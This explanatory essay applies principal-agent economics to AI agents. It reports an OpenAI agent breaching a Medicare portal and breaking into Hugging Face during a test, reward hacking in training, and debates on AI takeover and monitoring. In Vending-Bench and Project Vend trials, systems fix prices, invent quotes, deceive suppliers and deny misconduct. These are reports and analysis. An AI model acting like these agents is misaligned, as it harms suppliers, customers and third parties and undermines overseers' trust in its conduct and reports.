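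Australia's prime minister called the breach minor, and the government doesn't expect OpenAI to face consequences for it. The agent broke no current law, according to the HeadTopics report, and the police had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI also postponed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the breach became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

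The government now plans a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. It is also considering a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their AI systems from causing harm. A fine on the company alone would not come out of the executives' own money. Prosecutors would also have to show which steps were reasonable, the same difficulty victims face when they sue for negligence.

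### Paying for warnings

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Weil uses the same phrase for near misses. Under his proposal, a jury that thought OpenAI's tests carried a real chance of catastrophe could have awarded billions of dollars in punitive damages for the attack, and that prospect would have given Hugging Face far more reason to sue. The Medicare breach would have been a harder case, because a court would first have had to find a harm worth compensating.

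Victims can't sue over a breach they don't know about. OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to California, according to SGGP. In Australia, companies still decide whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. The company often has the evidence its victims would need, as DuPont did with C8.

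Large penalties could make this worse. In the earlier example, a company that hid its near miss would avoid a $30 billion award. If it thought it had a 50% chance of escaping detection, it would hide the incident unless it expected an extra penalty of more than $30 billion if caught. Australia plans to require companies to report such incidents by a deadline, and to give those that report on time some protection from penalties. That would reduce what a company loses by reporting, but too much protection would also give it less reason to prevent the next near miss.

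## Theory: does the problem carry over to AI systems

Economists developed principal-agent theory to describe people, who already want money, leisure and a good reputation when they are hired. The principal of an AI system faces some of the same difficulties, because she can't watch everything it does or write instructions for every case. But many of the usual remedies work only if the agent has interests of its own that pay or the threat of dismissal can appeal to, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems have such interests.

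### An AI system in the manager's job

Suppose Ruth replaces Daniel with an AI system that orders the stock and sets the prices. Daniel already wanted free evenings when he took the job. The system's goals come from its training, its instructions and the memories it builds up while working. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that no human fully controls or observes this mixture. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system has only the values people program into it, so it doesn't start out in conflict with its principal. A conflict can still arise because people can't specify its objective completely.

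Ruth's system may also serve its developer. Kolt (2026) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that profit-seeking companies build the most advanced AI agents. These companies might use a customer's confidential information to write advertisements or train new models. If the developer of Ruth's system also sold advertising to paint makers, the system might steer her towards expensive paint. Daniel similarly ordered from the firm he secretly owned, but here the profit would go to the developer.

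The system also has information that Ruth doesn't. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, list three things a principal can't easily see: what the system has read during the task, how its numerical weights produce its behaviour, and its actual reasoning, since it may compose its explanation afterwards. In other ways she is better placed than she was with Daniel, because a computer can record every price the system changes. But if it changes 10,000 prices a day and she spends ten seconds on each, checking one day's changes will take her nearly 28 hours.

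In the earlier formula, a manager takes a wasteful project when B > a × C + K. If an AI system doesn't care about money or about keeping its job, the right side is zero. That would be disastrous in Daniel's case, but the system may also have no use for a grand headquarters, which makes B zero too. Its lack of a stake does harm only if something else takes the place of B, such as a badly chosen target. In *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the business professor Wei Jiang gives the example of an AI system that stopped all the trains when researchers asked it for a railway network with the lowest risk of collisions.

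Unlike Daniel, the system can be copied, so Ruth could test a copy on a thousand simulated versions of March before trusting it with the shop. But if 5,000 shops use the same system and it misreads a supplier's price list, they may all order the wrong stock on the same morning, whereas 5,000 human managers would make different mistakes. Copying also makes dismissal a strange threat, because the other copies will carry on working if Ruth switches hers off.

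### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions so that it learns to act in ways that score highly. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this rule to a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation, and would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's. In practice, people can hardly ever write one. For example, a farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably hasn't agreed with the buyer what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

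Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't think of every situation, and covering all the ones they can think of would take too much work. They can't reward a quality if they don't know how to teach a system to recognise it, just as a court can't enforce a term if it can't check the facts. They may also leave gaps on purpose and fill them when they know more. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets collecting points without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible response to every possible input.

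If gaps are unavoidable, rewarding the measurable part of a job more strongly can worsen overall performance, as Holmstrom and Milgrom showed for people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. A designer can reward it for arriving quickly much more easily than for helping other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving. The comparison with people isn't exact, because Daniel neglected the stockroom when he lacked time, and a computer may have time for both jobs. But it still has to choose when the tasks themselves conflict, as driving fast and helping other drivers do.

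When a contract can't cover everything, economists sometimes recommend selling the business to the agent, so that all its profits and losses are his. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI systems. A social network that uses an AI system to label users' photographs could base the system's reward on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage, all of which an offensive label would probably hurt. Ideally, they write, the system's goal would be people's true values. But a company's results are a poor substitute for those values when the company doesn't pay for the harm it does. If Ruth's system aimed to maximize her whole profit, it would skip the heater checks for the same reason she does.

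### The norms that fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. Suppose Ruth pays a mover for each box the mover carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover walks around a vase in the way because breaking it might mean having to pay for it, losing future work or feeling ashamed. A robot that gets a point for each box, and whose training included no vases, would knock it over. If going around the vase would take as long as moving two boxes, the robot gains two points by breaking it, whether the vase is worth $5 or $5,000.

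A penalty for broken vases would fix only this case. A general penalty for disturbing the surroundings would discourage the robot from moving boxes. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, breaking the vase may be right, unless it is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict what the people around them would condemn and treat that prediction as a penalty, rather than systems with a community's norms written in by designers. They compare this ability to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined onlooker through whose eyes people judge their own conduct.

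Today's language models can usually explain why a mover shouldn't break a vase, but this meets only half of that requirement, because a system could predict disapproval correctly and give it no weight. Even a real conscience doesn't solve the whole problem, since the negligent directors Smith described presumably had one.

### Whether abler agents do more damage

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, at the expense of what people really want. Systems that seek influence may also spread until people can no longer regain control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that he knew of nothing in the research on principals and agents to support a prediction of losses on that scale.

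Hanson expected the losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If Daniel adds $100,000 of value and wastes a tenth of it, Ruth is left with $90,000. If a cleverer manager adds $200,000 and wastes a tenth, she is left with $180,000. She would be worse off with the cleverer manager only if he wasted more than 55%. Researchers have found that agents cause more trouble when their actions are harder to see, when they are harder to replace, and when they can coordinate more easily, but Hanson knew of no finding that cleverer agents cause more trouble. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents and usually predict modest losses. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and argued that the monarch wouldn't obviously do better with less capable ones. He concluded that anyone who expects disaster from AI systems has to explain why they differ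 from other agents.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that the existing models can't settle the question. Most of them assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out surprises. In one imagined disaster, people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Listing the possible actions in advance also limits how much difference an agent's intelligence can make. If an agent can only work or shirk, a genius who shirks does his employer no more harm than anyone else who does.

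Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two. Most models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, an objection Stuart Armstrong had already raised. Carlier and Davidson worried less about this because they thought people could enforce contracts with AI systems about as clever as themselves, and would stop using any system that escaped enforcement. But people might discover that enforcement had failed only after they had come to depend on the system.

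They also thought Hanson had misread Christiano. In economics, an agency rent is the extra amount an agent earns because the principal can't see everything he knows and does. It measures only what he gains from the job, not what he later does with the money. Suppose Daniel quietly takes $5,000 a year for ten years, then spends the $50,000 on a rival shop that drives Ruth out of business. His rent was modest, and most of the damage came from the rival shop. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually high rents.

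Armstrong answered the story of the young monarch with historical cases, such as Edward V of England, who lost his throne and probably his life to his protector, Richard III. But advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too. These cases would count against Hanson only if child rulers fell more often than adult ones, and Armstrong did not compare the two.

Hanson replied that critics can accuse any economic theory of resting on unproven assumptions, and that he had claimed only that the other side had to make the case. That is a fair request, but if hardly anyone has modelled clever agents with weak principals, the lack of alarming results is weak evidence of how dangerous such agents are. Carlier and Davidson thought new models could help estimate the rents. These would rise if agents were harder to monitor, but might fall if the ease of copying AI systems increased competition. But copies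 might coordinate more easily, which Hanson lists among the things that make agency problems worse.

### Pay, monitoring and punishment

Kolt examines three ways of controlling agents: incentives before they act, monitoring while they act, and enforcement afterwards. He thinks each may fail with AI agents. Incentives may fail because, as the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it, "robots don't necessarily care about money". Many failures also have nothing to do with motives. For example, if a customer service system gives a wrong answer because the question is new to it, offering it a bonus won't improve the answer. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own.

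Monitoring is hard even with people, because a principal often hires an agent for skills she doesn't have. AI agents are even harder to monitor because of their speed, scale and unpredictability. If people have to check everything, they lose much of the benefit of delegating. Other AI systems could do the checking, but Kolt warns that they can fail in the same ways. Suppose a checking system misses one bad order in ten. Adding a second system that makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate would reduce that to one in a hundred, but adding a copy that misses the same orders would leave it at one in ten.

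Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reason that a system whose goals match Ruth's loses little when she overrules it, so its willingness to ask her for help might be a sign that she can trust it. But a system with bad goals could learn to ask only about decisions that hardly matter to it. So Ruth would have to look at what it asks about, as well as how often it asks.

Kolt expects enforcement to be difficult when nobody can interpret a system's decisions. It is harder still because the law often depends on what somebody intended. Jiang describes trading systems that learned in simulations to place orders and quickly cancel them, because this moved prices in their favour. A trader who does this to deceive others commits a crime called spoofing, but the systems had only learned that it worked. She suggests making companies liable for the results regardless of intent, as they can be for dangerous products.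 This would again give the owners a stake in the results, as long as the company could pay.

Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic that economists' existing tools will work. They recommend better monitoring, feedback based on results, and screening that distinguishes systems with the right goals from those that only appear to have them. But their main illustration is an employer who can't see how hard a miner works and promises him a bonus if he finds gold. The bonus makes the miner work harder because he wants the money. Monitoring and screening don't require an AI system to want anything, so they should carry over more easily than bonuses.

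### Harm without a conflict of interest

LaCroix argues that a conflict of interest is neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem between people. Even if Ruth and Daniel both wanted the highest possible profit, he could order too much paint because she forgot to tell him about the roadworks. And if she could see everything he saw and did, she could in theory write a contract that made it in his interest to serve her, however different their wishes were.

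LaCroix thinks AI systems are different because a mismatch in goals can create the problem by itself. A comparison with Daniel suggests why. He has his own wishes and a separate contract that can outweigh them. An AI system's reward function has to serve as both, so if it is wrong, there may be nothing to outweigh it. But what Ruth can see still matters, because she could switch the system off if she noticed the mistake in time.

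Even a system that did exactly what its principal wanted, and hid nothing from her, could fail other people. LaCroix gives the example of software that uses past arrests to predict where crimes will happen. If the police arrested too many people in one district, the software can send them back there, and the residents have the least power to correct it. He therefore treats aligning AI with human values as a matter of governance as well as engineering, because people have to decide whose interests a system should serve and who may challenge it. Better monitoring of the software by the police department would help the residents only if the department wanted to treat them fairly.

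### Giving AI systems something to lose

If pay and punishment don't influence AI systems because they own nothing, the law could let them control property and threaten to take it away. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by humans. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Every official action would need a secure digital certificate, which the human owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could grant limited powers to other AI systems.

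The proposal starts from the difficulty of knowing whom to punish when AI systems cause harm. In its opening story, a man lets an AI system improve his slow internet connection. The system makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility. A-corps would have registered human owners, so a court could trace each certified action to a person. That person might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

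The threat of a lawsuit is also meant to influence the AI systems themselves. The argument doesn't require the systems to be conscious or to enjoy being rich, only to have goals, since almost any long-term goal takes money, energy and computing power. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million could gain $50,000 by a shortcut that carries a 20% chance of a $400,000 damages award. The damages would average $80,000, which is more than the gain, so the shortcut would on average leave less money for whatever the A-corp's managers are trying to achieve, and they should refuse it.

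This works only if the managers expect to need the money later. A system whose goal is to finish one job by Friday loses nothing if a court takes the company's money the following year. A chief executive about to retire is in a similar position, but has more to lose. An A-corp that could do far more harm than it could pay for would also be judgment-proof, as any other company would be in that position.

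The certificate doesn't guarantee that the systems inside a company share a goal, either. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to choose their subordinates carefully, because a system with other goals could spend the company's assets pursuing those goals. Companies that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave more like a single agent that responds sensibly to the law. But the same competition could favour companies that are good at gaining resources, whatever they use those resources for. Christiano fears the spread of influence-seeking systems for a similar reason. Arbel and colleagues also list the objection that A-corps could lead to an AI oligarchy and gradually leave people with less power.

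Kolt cites a different objection, from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. If developers made an AI system care about its own resources, it would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Suppose an A-corp orders Ruth's stock in return for 10% of her profit, and a paint supplier offers the A-corp a secret $1,000 commission on an order that will cost her an extra $3,000. The A-corp would lose $300 of its share and gain $1,000, so its managers would have a reason to accept. They would lose money by accepting only if the A-corp's share were more than a third of the profit. An AI system with no use for money would have no reason to take the commission.

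Arbel and colleagues would answer that AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their creators and users. If Ruth's system has such goals, refusing to let it control property won't remove them, and will leave a court with nothing to take from it. But if it has no such goals, giving it property to protect could create the conflict that Ruth avoided by replacing Daniel.

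## Tests of AI systems entrusted with other people's business

Since early 2025, researchers have tested AI systems by having them run shops and advise customers. None of the systems owned any part of the business. Some carelessly ignored available information. Others made errors, gave too much away to please customers, or raised their score at other people's expense. The lack of ownership could explain some of this behavior, but training and ability usually explain it better.

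### Claude's shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, consisting of a little fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude's instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also called it the "owner", but it was one in name only because it couldn't keep the profits.

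The shop lost money, partly through what looks like carelessness. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, Claude quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

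Claude also made plain errors. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March it reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody gained from these mistakes, so they look more like the result of incompetence than of bad motives.

The discounts are harder to classify. Customers talked Claude into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item that cost the shop $2 and normally sold for $2.50 would sell at a loss, for about $1.88. Claude announced an end to the discount codes, then brought them back within days.

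A shop assistant with no share of the profit might also give his friends discounts, because he enjoys their gratitude and the owner pays for the discounts. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Both explanations can be true, since training may have made customers' approval a private benefit to Claude, which had no stake in the profit to outweigh it.

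### An AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic let it see what it had paid for each item and gave it a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

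The shopkeeper still had no stake in the shop, so the lack of one can't by itself have made the first shop fail. But Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a chief executive called Seymour Cash, an AI system based on the same model, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. A full refund costs the shop four times as much as a 25% discount, so the extra refunds could outweigh the savings on discounts. Seymour Cash and the shopkeeper also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".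 Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour Cash.

Anthropic had separated proposals from approval, as Fama and Jensen recommended, but Seymour Cash and the shopkeeper overlooked many of the same problems. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both systems agreed. Another employee had to tell them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Employees also misled the shopkeeper during a vote on the chief executive's name. It announced that one of them, Mihir, was now the real chief executive, and Anthropic had to restore Seymour Cash to the post.

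Many of these customers were trying to make the shop fail. Anthropic later put a similar shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where reporters did the same. The shop began with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. An ordinary shop would attract fewer such customers, but it might also have nobody to correct its mistakes.

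### A simulated year

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put several AI systems in charge of a simulated vending machine, which, unlike a real shop, can be run repeatedly from the same starting conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every system had some runs that collapsed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order, or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. The collapses showed no clear connection with when a system's working memory filled up, so a shortage of memory probably didn't cause them. The systems' lack of a stake in the business doesn't explain the collapses well either, because the same system could succeed in one run and collapse in another with its stake unchanged.

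In the current version, a system starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a company that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

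Later systems have done much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which had beaten its rivals earlier in 2026, averaged just over $8,000. Neither system had a stake in the business, so the improvement must have another cause, most likely greater ability. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. A human owner might do better partly because the money was hers, but the test can't show this because no system had a stake.

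### Profits at other people's expense

As the systems became better at making money, Andon Labs found them cheating. Some of this happened in its Arena, where several systems run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed them to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

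Claude's conduct did not steadily improve with newer versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and did not repeat their other deceptive conduct, but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 was the only system to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. The model called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

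In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two systems were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent the other systems about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs found that this didn't explain the whole difference.

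In a vending test in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to get better terms from suppliers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese system Kimi K3 broke one. It paid customers just $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. Days earlier, according to the Japanese website TechFeed, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That finding came from Anthropic's standard audits, and a system that behaves honestly in those may behave differently when it is competing for money.

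Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026, gives results for three more systems. Each ran the business alone six times, and the three then played four Arena games together. None colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. The balances below come from the solo runs, but some of the conduct described comes from the Arena games.

| System | Average final balance | Conduct |
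|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes and broke truces |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 | Fixed prices and misdirected competitors |

A larger share of the profit wouldn't have given these systems a reason to stop. Keeping goods without paying for them raises the final balance, so a manager who owned the whole business would have the same incentive. But a human manager would risk a lawsuit, a damaged reputation and perhaps a guilty conscience. The systems had no money or career to lose, so it may matter that they had no stake in outsiders' losses.

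Training still explains the differences between systems better, since they all had the same goal and no stake in the outcome. In the Arena runs with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids the acts that are easiest to detect rather than those that do the most harm, but warns against reading too much into one test.

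Cheating didn't reliably improve results, either. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. With so few games, its other decisions or luck could explain that.

### What a year in a game leaves out

No real supplier lost money in these simulations, and Fable 5 sometimes took this into account. In one run it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Some of the cheating may therefore be like bluffing at poker, which people who are honest in business also do. But a system can't be relied on to keep such conduct within a game. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a test.

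The scoring may also encourage cheating, because only the balance at the end of the year counts, and a supplier who discovers the deception later can't change it. A longer test might make honesty more profitable, since cheated suppliers could refuse to deal with the system again. It might also reveal damage that takes more than a year to appear, as the damage from DuPont's use of C8 did.

Small tests can also miss rare disasters. If a system ruined its business once in every hundred runs, a test of five runs would miss the problem about 95% of the time. An owner reassured by the results might then use the system in a thousand shops, and it would ruin about ten of them.

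Evidence from real businesses would be better, but there is little so far. Andon Labs had installed seven AI-run vending machines by August 2025, all in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Customers there are probably more curious and forgiving than most. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AI systems start real businesses from their own ideas. One business, which sells funeral programmes, had lost $503 after two sales, and another, Santa Picked Up, had lost $177 after four. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses don't show that the systems would fail in the long run.

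### Dearer flights for richer users

An AI system that recommends flights works for a client rather than running a business. A human travel agent on commission has a reason to steer rich clients towards expensive tickets. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems would do the same without a commission.

One study ran 325,000 trials on 13 systems. In each trial, the system recommended five flights from Denver to Chicago, five health insurance plans, or five doctoral programmes in computer science. It chose from the same 200 options at the same prices for every user. The 32 imaginary users were all called Alex, and half were rich. Each rich user had a poor counterpart with the same kind of job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In most trials the system could look up these details or read the user's emails, but nobody told it to take wealth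 into account.

Eight of the 13 systems consistently recommended more expensive options to rich users than to poor users who made the same request. The gap was largest overall for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. For GPT-5.5, it was $92 and $122. Rich users' flights cost $85 more on average than those recommended when the systems knew nothing about the user, and poor users' flights cost $51 less.

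The gap almost disappeared when the researchers blocked access to the user's financial information, but blocking other details could widen it. When GPT-5.5 had no access to the user's job, for example, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because it relied more on the financial details it still had.

A good human assistant might recommend a more expensive flight to a rich user who asks only for "a flight", since that user may prefer business class. The evidence of disloyalty is clearer when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to that request with flights averaging $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones. Each list had five flights, so its average price had to be higher than the cheapest flight's $91, but it should have been the same for rich and poor users. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instruction much better, with gaps of $21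 and $20.

A numerical limit worked better still. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable systems, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test an instruction to ignore the user's wealth, so we don't know whether that would work. Their imaginary users were clearly rich or clearly poor, whereas real users' wealth may be harder to infer. Each trial was a single request, so the test didn't allow for users correcting a bad recommendation, as real users can.

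No system earned anything from a more expensive ticket, so a conflict of interest like the travel agent's can't explain the results. GPT-5-nano retrieved the financial information but had a flight gap of only $13, so finding the information doesn't necessarily lead a system to act on it. The most likely explanation is that training teaches systems to fit their recommendations to the user, and that some let this outweigh what the user asked for. Rewarding a system for saving the user money might correct that, but it would also give the system a reason to book the cheapest seat for a user who wanted comfort.

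### Instructions and rewards

Project Vend and Vending-Bench can't show whether payment would improve a system's conduct, because neither compared systems that could earn something for themselves with systems that couldn't. Seymour Cash's sales targets put pressure on the shopkeeper, but it earned nothing for itself by meeting them.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, changed what AI systems were supposed to aim for, which is related to changing their rewards but distinct from it. Each system chose how much an imaginary person should work, after seeing each option's score and the weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet needs and fatigue it would bring. The experiment used five AI systems, three settings for the randomness of their answers, five income profiles, three tax schedules and four sets of instructions, for a total of 900 combinations. The 4,500 runs allow five for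 each.

When told to serve the person faithfully, the systems chose the highest-scoring option in every run. When the instructions added a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly chose the best option. GLM, a Chinese system, tended to choose too little work, and a small GPT model tended to choose too much. Qwen, another Chinese system, erred in both directions. A worker who delegated the choice might therefore get different hours from different systems, even with the same instructions.

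Telling the systems to be loyal wasn't enough if they couldn't apply the instruction. They ranked the options correctly when given the scores, but much less reliably when given only a formula for calculating them. Offering a reward wouldn't help a system that couldn't do the calculation.

Promising a system $100 and checking whether its answers improved would not properly test the reward. The mention of money alone might change the answers, because people in the system's training texts wrote more carefully when money was involved. Researchers could offer one group of runs real computing time that the system could use later, and give another group a nearly identical message making clear that it would receive nothing. If both groups improved equally, the wording would explain the improvement. If only the first improved, that would be evidence that the reward itself mattered.

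The choice of task would matter too. Rewarding a system for finding the cheapest flight would help a user who had asked for that, but rewarding it for a vending machine's final balance would give it another reason to cheat suppliers.
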